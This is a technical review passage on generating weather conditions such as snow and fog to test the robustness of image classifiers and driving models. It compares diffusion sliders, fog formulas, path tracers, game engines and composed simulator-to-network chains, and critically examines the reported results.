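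A continuous scale also gives each picture a failure point, the lowest scale at which a classifier misclassifies it. With snow, failures accumulate gradually as the scale increases. With the cartoon style, many occur around scale 1.5, and the researchers suggest that classifiers may start to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of these failures come from the labels, since a cartoon fox arguably fits both "fox" and "comic book".

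The researchers also compared their generated weather with real weather in photographs from a dataset called OOD-CV, using a ResNet-50 trained on that dataset's ordinary pictures. The model classified about 95% of the generated pictures correctly up to scale 1.5 and began to fail at 2. On the real photographs it scored 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog, though only 24 photographs showed fog. The researchers attribute the lower scores to other problems in the photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. The generated weather may also be easier to see through, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

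### The same number, different snow

A renderer can put ten centimetres of snow on every car in a test. With a diffusion model, neither the word "snowy" nor an adapter scale of 2 specifies a depth. *CNS-Bench* also trains separate adapters for a snowy fox and a snowy school bus, and nothing in the training makes the same scale produce the same amount of snow on both.

In its own measurements, CLIP scored the picture as a better match for the condition in only 73% of cases when the scale rose by 0.5. In a user study, people could clearly identify the condition in 24% of pictures at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Flat accuracy up to scale 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can handle light snowfall, because many of the pictures may contain hardly any snow.

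Comparisons between classifiers on the same pictures are still fair, so the changes in ranking are still valid. But a claim that a model performs better in fog than in snow "at scale 2" means little, and an average over classes combines results for different amounts of snow.

Commercial and research editing tools have the same problem. *UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan et al., 2026) describes three faults in existing sliders: dead zones where the picture hardly changes, jumps where it changes abruptly, and reversals where a higher setting partly undoes the edit. A jump can make a classifier seem to fail suddenly as the edit gets stronger, when the abrupt change is in the slider.

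### Ways to calibrate severity

Like ImageNet-C, *CNS-Bench* divides a model's error by AlexNet's, but it uses the increase in error over the unshifted pictures instead of the total error. This stops a very severe shift from dominating the average. However, the correction applies to each shift as a whole, so it doesn't account for differences between individual pictures. It also measures difficulty for AlexNet, so a shift that barely affects AlexNet makes every other model look fragile.

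Serrano-Lozano and colleagues calibrate each picture separately, using a perceptual distance D, a network's estimate of how different two pictures look to people. They require the distance from the original to grow in proportion to the slider value s:

D(original, edit at s) = s · D(original, full edit)

They trained an adapter towards this goal, then respaced its settings to remove the remaining unevenness. They measured distance with DreamSim, which correlated at 0.86 with people's judgements of how much a picture had changed, compared with 0.74 for a plain pixel difference. Respacing alone can't repair a slider with reversals. When they tried it on an older method, SliderEdit, its measured reversals grew by 34%.

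Their conclusion that a slider value now has the same meaning across images and edits is too strong for a robustness test. The right-hand side of the equation contains the full edit, which differs from picture to picture. If the full edit gives one street a dusting of snow and another a blizzard, the halfway setting will also give them different amounts of snow. D also counts every visible change, so an unwanted change to a building's colour adds to the measured severity of the snow.

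Human ratings of the condition itself would be a better basis. *ScoreDial* (Tang, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) fits a small model R to 100–479 pictures that people have rated for one attribute, such as the translucency of soap. A tester requests a value c on the rating scale, and the generator takes c as an input. During denoising, the software repeatedly scores the emerging picture with R and adjusts the picture to bring its score closer to c. On a scale from 0 to 1, all 200 test pictures ended within 0.05 of the requested value.

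That agreement is weak evidence on its own, because the generator was optimising R's score. Tang and colleagues therefore checked the pictures with a second scoring model and human raters. When they removed c as an input and kept only the corrections, R's scores still closely matched the requested values, but the second model measured less than half as much change in the attribute. With the full method, the requested value explained 79% of the variation in people's average ratings for soap and 67% for the apparent slip resistance of tyres.

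Nobody in that study rated snow, and the software generates new pictures instead of editing photographs. A few hundred snowy street photographs with ratings might be enough to adapt the idea. Testers could also skip the control step by generating pictures at many scales, having people rate the amount of snow in each, and grouping the results by rating.

Real photographs can provide the acceptable range for an edited image's statistics. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adds artificial rain and snow, and requires two image statistics for each to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles for real bad-weather photographs. The same check would work on diffusion edits, although matching two statistics doesn't make the snow realistic. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people in aerial search photographs, requires a measured statistic to rise or fall steadily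 with severity, but only on average over 20 images. The statistic can still move in the wrong direction for a single picture, which would make that picture's failure point unreliable.

For fog, a physical formula avoids this problem. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the depth d of every pixel in a driving photograph and lets a fraction exp(−0.06sd) of its light through the fog, where s is the fog's strength from 0 to 1. With d in metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 5% of its light at full strength and 22% at half strength, in any street. The result depends on the depth estimate, and the formula spreads the fog evenly, whereas a diffusion model can draw uneven banks of fog.

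## Comparing the generators on the same condition

Fog is a good condition for comparing generators because a one-line formula predicts how it changes each pixel, given the distance to the point shown there. A renderer can read that distance from its scene file, but a photograph doesn't contain it. Many of the differences between the generators follow from this.

### The fog formula

Fog scatters away part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and it also scatters daylight into the camera. Koschmieder's law combines the two effects:

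pixel = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of the point in clear weather, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A is the brightness of the fog itself, t is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog, d is the distance in metres, and β is the fog's density.

For example, a dark car might have J = 0.2, in fog with A = 0.8 and β = 0.03 per metre. At 20 metres, t is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, so the pixel value is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45, or about 0.47. At 100 metres, t is exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the pixel value is about 0.77, nearly the colour of the fog. Contrast is also multiplied by t. A difference of 0.3 between the car and a lighter wall beside it falls to 0.015 at 100 metres, about 4 brightness levels out of 255.

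Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is about 3/β. The fog in the example therefore has a visibility of 100 metres, and a tester can state δ in metres. The value of A is realistic. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) analysed over 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two collections. The average brightness of the fog was 0.64 in one collection and 0.86 in the other, with nearly equal amounts of red, green and blue.

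### Fog in a path tracer

The formula gives the fog one fixed brightness, regardless of nearby lamps. A path tracer can simulate the scattering. In Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin (2023), *SWEET*, each simulated path starts at the camera and travels a random distance, shorter on average in denser fog, before it hits a droplet. There it turns in a random direction, with probabilities that depend on droplet size. The path continues until it reaches a light source or is absorbed. Some paths hit several droplets before they reach a lamp, so the lamp's light also arrives from the area around it. The scattering produces a halo around the lamp and blurs the edges of objects.

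Ben-Daoued and colleagues compared their path tracer with the formula on two road scenes with 20 metres of visibility. The formula's images had no halos or blur, and they were too bright by day and too dark at night. At night, the formula almost erased a lamp that stayed bright in the path-traced image. In the town scene, two pedestrians were partly visible with the formula but not with path tracing, while on the open road the car ahead was visible only with path tracing. So a test based on the formula could make a detector look either better or worse than it is.

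The daytime difference depends partly on A. The researchers used the same value for both methods, and a lower one would have darkened the formula's images. They also compared the simulations with photographs of a real foggy motorway, but visibility there was 156 metres and the scene was different, so the comparison is better evidence that blur is present than of how much there is. Dumont's earlier work is better evidence for the physics, because its ray-traced fog closely matched physical measurements once the software traced at least 10 million rays, according to *Impacts of Fog Characteristics, Forward Illumination, and Warning Beacon Intensity Distribution*. SWEET traces that many in two to three seconds on an older graphics card, but the 2023 version draws surfaces without textures, which limits its use for testing a classifier.

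Ben-Daoued, Bernardin and Duthon (2024), in *A Comparative Review of the SWEET Simulator*, cite a finding that random path methods start to break down numerically in very dense fog, when βd reaches about 20. They expect a maximum of 12.5 on roads, which corresponds to looking through about 42 metres of fog with a visibility of 10 metres.

### Fog in a game engine

According to the same review, CARLA and many other real-time driving simulators use simplified laws such as the exponential loss in the formula. An engine has the exact distance to every surface, so it can apply the formula correctly by day, but applying it at night would reproduce the formula's errors around lamps.

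Unreal Engine also offers volumetric fog, which computes the fog's density and lighting at points throughout the camera's view. Epic Games' *volumetric fog in unreal engine* lists support for any number of lamps, with shadows, so the engine can draw a glow around a street light. For speed, the engine uses a coarse grid and smooths the result over several frames. Fast-changing lights therefore leave trails, according to Unreal's *Volumetric Fog feedback thread*. The suggested remedy is to stop the lamp from lighting the fog, but this also removes the glow that a night test may need. A reply in the thread suggests that moving headlights need a completely different technique, so this kind of fog is least reliable for oncoming traffic at night.

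Other engines render fog differently depending on distance. In Crytek's *Volumetric Fog*, the detailed method covers only the area near the camera, and a simpler formula without moving shadows supplements it. A car driving out of the fog might therefore change in appearance at the boundary between the two methods, for no physical reason.

The engine's δ also needs calibration. Epic Games' *exponential height fog in unreal engine* describes fog density as a global factor, with a second setting for how density changes with height. A tester can convert these settings to metres by placing black panels at known distances and measuring how much they fade.

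### Estimated depth on real photographs

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) defines 20 image alterations, called 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC), most of which use depth. For ordinary image collections, a neural network estimates the depth, which puts 3DCC between a renderer and an image editor. The alterations include fog, blur that leaves one distance in focus, and camera shake that smears near objects more than far ones. Adding lamps, changing the viewpoint and hiding objects behind others require a full 3D model of the scene, so these alterations aren't available for a typical photograph.

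To check the estimated depth, Kar and colleagues made 1,280 altered images of scanned rooms, once with true depth and once with estimated depth. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, which is high enough to compare averages but leaves over a third of the variation between images unexplained. They also compared their focus blur, but not their fog, with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, and found a correlation of 0.80.

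On ImageNet photographs, the new alterations changed some conclusions. The training method ANT did better than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on the 3D version. The severity levels still don't correspond to physical units such as visibility in metres, because Kar and colleagues set them so that the altered images were, on average, about as similar to the originals as those in ImageNet-C.

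Mohamed and Huang's program, Clear2Fog, does use metres. It takes a photograph and a visibility, and estimates depth with a network called Depth Pro, whose distances were wrong by about 15% on average on a standard driving dataset. A given percentage error in distance changes the image most where βd = 1, which is 33 metres in the example above. At that distance, a 15% overestimate would brighten the dark car by about 0.03, or 8 levels out of 255.

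A lower average error doesn't guarantee better fog. Another method, which fills in the gaps between laser measurements, had less than half Depth Pro's typical error in metres, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, so about a quarter of the sky's blue would show through in the example fog. It also took 26 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for Depth Pro. With either method, the tester can reuse one depth map per photograph for every value of δ.

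In a comparison of matched images, 22 people judged Clear2Fog more realistic than an older formula-based dataset 93% of the time. Detectors trained first on either kind of fog and then on real fog did not differ significantly in accuracy. In the detector experiment, both methods used Depth Pro's distances, so the older method's images weren't quite the same as the ones people judged. The results still suggest that details that look wrong to people may matter little to a detector.

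*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tests drone detectors at ten fog levels on the same frames, using a preset depth pattern instead of estimating depth. This makes the test repeatable. But the pattern ignores the photograph's content, so a drone 50 metres away gets the same amount of fog as one 500 metres away in the same part of the frame.

### Fog from a translator or an editor

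An unpaired translator learns from two sets of photographs, without distance data. It may learn to make small objects near the horizon paler, but it has no measure of how far away they are. In MUNIT, the style code acts equally across the whole picture, so a tester can't use it to set β. Differences in content between the two sets can also lead a translator to erase objects. Mohamed and Huang point out that fog usually keeps vehicles and pedestrians off the streets, which can create this kind of mismatch.

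A diffusion editor has seen many foggy scenes and can often make fog thicken with distance. Even if a depth map guides the edit, however, nothing forces the result to follow exp(−βd). A tester with measured distances can check by solving the formula for the density:

β = −ln[(A − pixel)/(A − J)]/d

Suppose the editor gives the dark car a brightness of 0.47 at 20 metres and an identical car 0.60 at 100 metres. The implied β is 0.03 for the near car and 0.011 for the far one, so the fog is almost three times thinner along the line of sight to the far car. Real fog can be patchy, so the picture may still be plausible, but no single visibility value describes it.

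### How realistic edited weather looks

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared four commercial and open image editors with two rule-based libraries, imgaug and albumentations. All six added fog, rain, snow and night to the same 40 clear-day driving photographs from ACDC, a dataset that also contains real photographs of these conditions.

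Three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each result with its original. They accepted a result only if the condition looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. That gave 480 verdicts per method. The models also assessed 40 real photographs of each condition.

The second measure used image features from CLIP and from DINOv3, a similar network. For each condition, the researchers calculated how far an edited picture was from real photographs of that condition, allowing for how much those photographs vary. They then subtracted the picture's distance to all the bad-weather photographs combined. A lower number means a closer match.

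| Method | Fog accepted | Night accepted | Accepted over all four conditions | Mean CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 98% | 96% | 95% | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 96% | 90% | 58 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92% | 84% | 86% | 47 |
| Flux Kontext | 74% | 18% | 63% | 100 |
| imgaug | 62% | 16% | 26% | 202 |
| albumentations | 64% | 13% | 24% | 300 |
| Real photographs | 99% | 100% | 96% | 0.2 to 3.2, by condition |

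The rule-based libraries did best in fog, though one judge complained that albumentations faded the foreground about as much as distant buildings, which happens when t is the same for every pixel. In rain, Qwen's images and real photographs both scored 93%. In snow, Qwen and Flux both scored 92.5%, against 91.7% for real photographs.

Ruck and colleagues conclude that the leading editors match or exceed real images for most conditions, but this depends heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99% of the real photographs and only 85% of Qwen's edits, so it could still tell them apart to some extent. The other two judges accepted nearly all of Qwen's edits. No human checked the judges' verdicts. The four editors ranked in the same order whichever judges scored them, and the researchers recommend treating the scores as rankings.

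The editors also beat the libraries on CLIP distance, but this measure is unreliable for night. Some of Flux's night images were almost completely black, yet they scored closer to real night photographs than well-lit scenes that every judge accepted. The large distances at night may also be partly due to the instructions, which specified a twilight atmosphere with clearly visible objects. The fog instruction specified light fog. The study therefore provides little evidence about dense fog or unlit roads, which are harder for a detector.

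The reasons for rejection matter most for testing. Of imgaug's rejections, 97.5% were only for looking unrealistic, while 74% of GPT-Image-1's and 67% of Qwen's were only for changed content. In one case, Qwen added convincing fog but removed a black car and a white van, which made the original labels wrong. Rejections for changed content alone made up about 10% of all verdicts for GPT-Image-1 and 4% for Qwen. The true rates of changed content may be higher, since a judge looking at a whole street could easily miss a changed digit on a sign.

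### Exact labels or wider variety

*SynthRender and I-AsSET* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the exact labels of rendered images and the wider variety of generated images, which may change an object's shape or size. The paper takes this argument from the literature and doesn't test it, since its experiments don't include a training set made by an image generator.

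The experiments show that some variety can be added within a renderer. SynthRender uses Blender's path tracer to make pictures of 32 small industrial parts. The researchers trained detectors on 4,000 rendered images and tested them on 508 real photographs. Mean average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, was 92.5% with carefully matched surface materials and 95.1% with random ones. Replacing random backgrounds with a 3D scan of the real test environment made almost no difference. These results apply to training, but unrealistic images are a bigger problem in a test.

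Scores on rendered images also didn't show a difference between the two detectors. Each scored 99.3% on new images from the generator it was trained on, but their scores on photographs differed by 2.6 points. Because of that training, the result doesn't apply directly to a model trained on photographs, but it shows that a test on rendered images can be too easy to distinguish two models.

### The four kinds of generator side by side

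Each entry in the table either cites a source or is marked as reasoning. The realism entries use different measures, so they don't rank the generators.

| | Path tracer | Game engine | Unpaired translator | Diffusion editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness of δ | Ben-Daoued and colleagues: visibility in metres | Epic Games: a density factor; reasoning: needs calibration | Robey and colleagues: eight numbers without units | Ruck and colleagues: a written instruction |
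| Factors available | Leclerc and colleagues: pose, camera, surface, background and more | PUG: pose, size, texture, light, camera; reasoning: also moving traffic | Reasoning: whatever differs between the two sets of photographs | Reasoning: almost anything a sentence can describe |
| Ground truth | Araya-Martinez and colleagues: exact, from the scene | Araya-Martinez and colleagues: automatic boxes, outlines and depth in CARLA | Cohen and colleagues: content can appear or vanish | Ruck and colleagues: objects sometimes vanish |
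| Realism | Ben-Daoued and colleagues: halos and blur | Ben-Daoued and colleagues: may be less accurate than physical simulation | Reasoning: depends on how well the two sets match | Ruck and colleagues: model judges accepted 74% to 98% of fog edits |
| Consistency over frames | Araya-Martinez and colleagues: consistent geometry between views | Reasoning: consistent geometry, though smoothing can delay changes in light | Reasoning: can flicker if it translates each frame separately | Reasoning: fog and details can change between separate edits |
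| Cost per image | Leclerc and colleagues: about 15 seconds for a complex scene | PUG: about a second at high quality | Reasoning: one pass through a network, after training | Reasoning: several to a hundred passes |
| Typical artefact | Ben-Daoued and colleagues: random noise | *Volumetric Fog feedback thread*: trails behind moving lights | Chu and colleagues: a hidden signal in the pixels | Ruck and colleagues: missing cars |

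### Which generator suits which question

Applying the fog formula to photographs with measured or estimated depth is a sensible way to start finding the visibility at which a detector begins to miss pedestrians by day. The formula gives an answer in metres, leaves every object in place and is quick to apply. Path tracing is worth the extra time for headlights or street lamps in fog, because the formula leaves out the halos. A game engine is suited to testing whether a car brakes in time, because it can run a closed-loop test.

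Diffusion editors are most useful for exploring conditions that nobody has modelled, such as fog over a flooded road with roadworks. A person can then check the images the model failed on to see whether the edit made their labels wrong. Checking only these images saves work, but it misses wrongly labelled images on which the model happened to give the expected answer. Translators are harder to recommend for fog. They make most sense for a team that already has clear and foggy photographs from the same camera and roads and wants to reproduce that camera's view of fog.

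These recommendations rest on how the generators work and on partial comparisons. None of the studies above makes the same foggy scene with all four kinds of generator and runs one detector on the results. Ben-Daoued and colleagues compare path tracing with the formula but run no detector. Ruck and colleagues also run no detector, and they include no renderer or unpaired translator. Mohamed and Huang run detectors but leave generative models out of their realism study because such models generally lack explicit control of visibility. It is therefore still unknown which generator best predicts a detector's failures in real fog.

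## Feeding one generator's output into another

A driving simulator can run a closed-loop test but is limited by its asset library, while a diffusion editor can draw a dust storm on request but has no record of where the cars are. Researchers therefore join the two in a chain, or composed generator, in which one generator's output becomes the next one's input. With a simulator G₁ and a network G₂, the model under test receives:

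G₂(G₁(scene, δ₁), δ₂)

Here δ₁ might be the positions of the cars and δ₂ the words "dust storm". The simulator still supplies labels, but they describe the image before G₂ changed it. Whether they remain correct depends largely on what one generator passes to the next.

### What the second generator receives

The simplest link passes on only the finished frame, which has three colour values per pixel. The engine computed those values from distances, materials and lighting, which the network can't reliably recover from the frame. A dark patch on the road could be a shadow, a puddle or new tarmac. To make a sunny street overcast, the network should remove the shadow but keep the tarmac, and the frame may not show which of these a dark patch is. But this link works with any simulator, because it needs no access to the engine's internals.

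Many rendering engines store the distance, orientation and material of the surface visible at each pixel in images called G-buffers (geometry buffers). If the network receives these along with the frame, it can identify a shadow on the road, because the shadow darkens the frame but doesn't change the road's stored base colour. The buffers describe only the nearest surface in view, so the network still can't recover a van hidden behind a lorry, or a street lamp above the frame that lights the road.

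Other chains start from photographs. Software reconstructs a street from recordings of a drive, often as a cloud of small coloured blobs (Gaussian splatting), and then renders it from new camera positions. A diffusion model repairs the faults in the rendered images. Most of the information loss happens before the repair. If the recordings never show the far side of a parked car, the diffusion model has to invent it. The sunlight during the drive usually becomes part of the blobs' colours, so it is hard to change later.

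In a closed-loop test, the second generator can use only the current frame and earlier ones, because the next frame depends on the model's last action. The generator can be slow, since the simulator can pause, but it can't require a whole clip as input. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), for example, turns plain simulated videos of robot arms into realistic ones, using a reference picture for the appearance. Its better renderer processes 158 frames at a time, about 6.6 seconds of video, so the robot's movements must be complete before rendering starts. Each clip begins from the last frame of the previous one, and errors can build up over a long video.

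### A diffusion model inside a driving simulator

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, built a chain for closed-loop tests in Udacity's driving simulator. At each step, their software takes the camera frame, changes its appearance and gives the result to a lane-keeping model. The model's driving command goes back to the original simulator, which moves the car and records any crash. They compared three ways of changing the frame with diffusion models:

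- **Instruction editing**, with sentences such as "change season to autumn".
- **Inpainting** of everything except the road, which the simulator marks exactly.
- **Inpainting with refinement**, which adds noise to the inpainted frame and denoises all of it, guided by an edge map of the original. This blends the road into the new scenery but can also alter the road.

The researchers generated images for 52 conditions, including smoke, dusk, Tokyo and Morocco. They then chose nine for driving tests by measuring how far each condition's images were from the models' training images. Sunny, summer and afternoon were the closest, autumn, desert and winter were in between, and dust storm, forest and night were the farthest.

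After each edit, a segmentation network marks the road in the original and edited frames, and the software rejects the edit if the similarity score for the two road shapes is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check rejected about 48% of the instruction edits, 12% of the refined images and under 1% of the inpainted ones.

The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per frame and could generate different scenery in each frame, which would make the forest flicker as the car drove through it. Baresi and colleagues therefore used distillation, which trains a small, fast network to imitate a large one. They trained a CycleGAN, the unpaired translator described earlier, for each combination of condition and strategy, using 2,000 original frames and their edited versions. Each CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per frame.

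The 27 CycleGANs and four lane-keeping models gave 108 simulations of 2,000 steps each. The models left the lane or hit something 600 times, compared with 31 times under the simulator's own conditions. A run took 16.0 minutes instead of 15.7, an increase of 2%. Adding up the published counts by strategy gives the following totals, with 12 runs behind each of the first three numbers in a row:

| Strategy | Familiar conditions | In between | Unfamiliar conditions | All failures | Failures per run |
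|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 | 11.4 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 | 2.7 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 | 2.6 |

### Checking the 600 failures

Baresi and colleagues describe this as 20 times as many failures as the simulator's own conditions reveal. But they compare totals, and they don't report how many runs produced the 31 failures in the simulator's own conditions. If each of the four driving models ran once in each of four built-in conditions, those 16 runs would average 1.9 failures, compared with 5.6 per run in the generated conditions, a ratio of about three. For the two inpainting strategies, the ratio would be about 1.4.

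Instruction editing accounts for more than two thirds of the failures, and people rated its images the least realistic of the three strategies. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may mislead the driving models even when the road is correct, and note that these images were further from the training data. Both explanations are plausible, but testers can learn about real deserts or dust storms only from failures caused by the condition itself. The vision transformer among the four models failed 49 times with instruction editing and 46 times with refinement, so most of the extra failures with instruction editing came from the three convolutional networks.

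A tester could help separate the two causes by training a CycleGAN to reproduce the simulator's ordinary frames and running the driving models on its output. Any additional failures would come from the chain, since the condition would be unchanged. The study's familiar conditions are close to this control, and the driving models failed 69 times in them.

The road check is less accurate than its headline figure suggests. Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of original and edited frames, half of which the check had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the pairs:

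| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the edit | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the edit | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports that the check wrongly accepted 3% of images, or 3 of all 87 pairs. Rejected images never reach the driving model, so the share that matters is 3 of the 51 accepted pairs, or 6%. People did not agree on three other accepted pairs. If the road had changed in all three, the share would be 12%. The check also rejected 16 good edits, which mostly wastes time.

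Even the 6% figure doesn't apply directly to the driving tests, because people judged the diffusion models' images, for both road shape and realism, while the driving models received CycleGAN's imitations. Inpainting leaves the road's pixels untouched, but a CycleGAN trained on inpainted frames redraws the whole frame and can change the road. The software checks CycleGAN's frames during the drive, but the paper doesn't report how many fail. A diffusion model can replace a rejected image by starting from different noise, whereas CycleGAN would return the same image again. The check compares only the area of the road, so an edit that erased a lane marking could pass.

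Baresi and colleagues left snow and rain out of the generated conditions because a slippery road can require different driving, and their chain changes the image but not the friction. This is a sensible way to protect the labels, but it excludes two of the most common kinds of bad weather. They kept "winter", although an editor asked for winter may well add snow.

The 2% increase in running time also excludes training time. The researchers trained 36 CycleGANs, including nine for a second simulator, in just over 150 hours of GPU time, or about four hours each. Using the diffusion models directly would have added between 37 and 61 minutes to a run. Each of the other 27 networks was used in only four runs, so distillation probably saved little or no computing time in this study. It would save more in a longer test campaign, and it should reduce the flicker in either case.

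### Red lights in CARLA

Baresi and colleagues also tested InterFuser, a driving model that uses three cameras and a laser scanner, in a second simulator, CARLA. For city driving, the edits had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights as well as the shape of the road, and the check compared each class separately. In ten scenarios with CARLA's default weather, InterFuser broke no rules and hit nothing. In the generated conditions, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, and the average share of each route it completed fell from 84.3% to 77.6%. Runs took 20% longer than without the network, which had to process three larger images at each step.

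The check compares where the traffic lights are in the image, not which lamp is lit. If the CycleGAN turned a red lamp grey or green, the frame could pass, and CARLA would still record a red-light infraction when the car drove on. This error could account for 25 of the 28 failures. Viewing the frames just before each infraction could rule this out.

The comparison also uses only CARLA's default weather, and the simulator's own night, rain and fog settings might have exposed some of the same failures. The laser scans come directly from the simulator, so in a generated dust storm the camera images contain dust but the scans don't. This probably makes the test easier than a real storm for a model that combines both kinds of data.

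### Passing the scene buffers to the network

In *CARLA2Real*, Pasios and Nikolaidis (2025) give the network CARLA's G-buffers and a map of object classes as well as its frame. The network then makes the frame look like photographs from a real dataset. They sped up an existing method by reducing its generator from four layers to one and using optimised software, and it then ran at 13 frames per second on a single graphics card.

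They took a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of German streets, and ran it on different versions of the same simulated frames. VSAIT is a translator that receives only the frame. The table shows the average overlap with the correct regions:

| Images | Newer, detailed town | Older, simpler town |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own frames | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| VSAIT, frame only | 31.2% | 37.9% |
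| CARLA2Real, frame and buffers | 34.6% | 44.0% |
| Real Cityscapes photographs | 51.5% | 51.5% |

CARLA2Real closed about a quarter of the gap to real photographs in the newer town and over half in the older one. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the towns' layout and the objects' shapes, which changing the appearance of the images is not meant to alter. The test favours the chain a little, because the network learned to imitate the dataset the segmentation model was trained on. A segmentation model trained on other photographs might gain less.

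The simulator's materials limit how useful the buffers are. In CARLA, the buffer for metal mostly distinguishes one vehicle type from another, and Pasios and Nikolaidis dropped two other buffers because they were entirely black. In the faster of the tool's two modes, the class map can be one frame out of sync with the image, which produces ghosting beside objects when the car turns quickly. Testers should therefore use the slower, synchronised mode.

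*NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole frame. Its video diffusion model receives five buffers (distance, surface direction, base colour, metalness and roughness) and a text prompt that sets the weather and time of day. The model does not receive the simulator's lighting, so it has to produce shadows and reflections that match the prompt.

Simulated videos come with exact buffers but don't look realistic, so Lu and colleagues train the network in two stages. It first learns to follow the buffers on 1,795 simulated clips, then learns realistic appearance from 5,819 real clips, whose buffers another network has estimated. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the part of the network that reads the buffers so that errors in the estimates can't damage it.

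They measured realism by comparing the statistics of the generated videos with those of real driving videos, where a lower distance is better. To measure changes in geometry, they ran a depth-estimation network on the simulator's video and the generated one and averaged the difference. On scenes from CARLA, the choice of inputs made a large difference:

| Input besides the text | Distance from real videos | Depth error |
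|---|---|---|
| Distance buffer only | 812 | 0.060 |
| Edge map only | 775 | 0.040 |
| Base colour only | 669 | 0.041 |
| All five buffers | 600 | 0.032 |

The distance buffer alone gave the worst depth error. Lu and colleagues explain that it represents near and far parts of an outdoor scene poorly, and it contains no road markings. When they let the second stage change the part that reads the buffers, instead of keeping it frozen, the distance from real videos rose to 730 and the depth error to 0.039. When they trained on simulated and real clips together, the network sometimes drew the front of a car where its rear should be. In a driving test, that would turn a car driving away into one that is approaching.

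Among complete systems, NeuralSRender came closest to real videos on the CARLA scenes, scoring 600 compared with 982 for the next best (lower is closer). Its lead was small on a second set of simulated scenes, at 980 compared with 997. Two of the three rival systems had slightly lower depth errors on CARLA, at 0.030 and 0.032, but they also changed the videos' appearance less, which makes geometry easier to preserve.

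A low average depth error is weak evidence that every object is still present. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, so losing one would barely change the average. The five buffers also contain no emitted light, so a lit brake light or traffic signal may reach the network only as the lamp's base colour, and the network could render it as either on or off. Running a detector for pedestrians and lit signals on both videos would be a more relevant check for driving tests.

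### Keeping the traffic and rewriting the background

*Dreamland* (Mo, Leng and colleagues, 2025) deliberately lets the network change some of the geometry. It divides a simulated scene into traffic, road layout and background, and leaves the first two unchanged because a tester needs to control them. An editing model changes the background's depth and class maps, for example to replace the simulator's sparse surroundings with buildings and trees. An image generator then draws the whole scene from the combined maps.

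The extra step lets the chain add buildings that the simulator's asset library lacks. On 16,000 scenes, Mo and colleagues cut the distance from real images to 51, about half the 106 of an earlier system, SimGen. Agreement with the simulator's class map rose from 0.75 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the network that labels the generated images, but the final generator can also depart from the maps. Copying the traffic layer exactly into the maps therefore doesn't guarantee that every vehicle appears correctly in the image.

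### Repairing a reconstructed street

*DiffusionHarmonizer* (Zhang, Tóthová and colleagues, 2026) repairs frames from reconstructed streets. These frames have blurred or missing areas when the camera leaves the recorded route, and cars inserted from another recording have the wrong colours and no shadows. The network receives the current frame and up to four of its own earlier outputs, so it can run in a closed loop. It takes 212 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 2,827 for a video-editing model.

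The editor was trained on pairs of damaged and clean images. For shadows, for example, the pairs came from rendering the same scenes with and without shadows, and from putting reconstructed cars back into their own streets without shadows. With the camera two metres to the side of the original route, the repaired frames scored 0.92 for structural similarity to the input, against 0.83 for the best rival. People preferred the editor's results to those of three rival editors in 84% to 90% of comparisons.

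High similarity to the input is reassuring where the reconstruction is good, but where it is missing or wrong, neither the input nor people's preference shows whether the network restored what was really there. For places that a camera visited, a tester could check this by holding back some of the recorded photographs, reconstructing the street without them, and comparing the repaired frames with those photographs. The check isn't possible for places no camera visited.

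*Cam2Sim* (2026) places reconstructed streets inside CARLA and feeds the rendered frames to a driving model without using a diffusion model to repair them. In its one urban scenario, the driving model's behaviour was closer to real drives with these frames than with CARLA's own images.

### Test tools and image improvers

The chains differ greatly in how close their evaluations come to a robustness test:

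| Chain | What its developers evaluated |
|---|---|
| Baresi and colleagues | Failures of driving models in closed-loop tests |
| *Cam2Sim* | Image quality, and closed-loop driving compared with real drives |
| Pasios and Nikolaidis | Similarity of image features, and segmentation on separate frames; no closed-loop driving results |
| Lu and colleagues | Image quality and geometry, and use as training data |
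| Mo and colleagues | Image quality and geometry, and use as training data |
| Wang and colleagues, DemoFoundry | Image quality, match between video and robot movements, and use as training data |
| Zhang and colleagues, DiffusionHarmonizer | Image quality, structure and smoothness over time |

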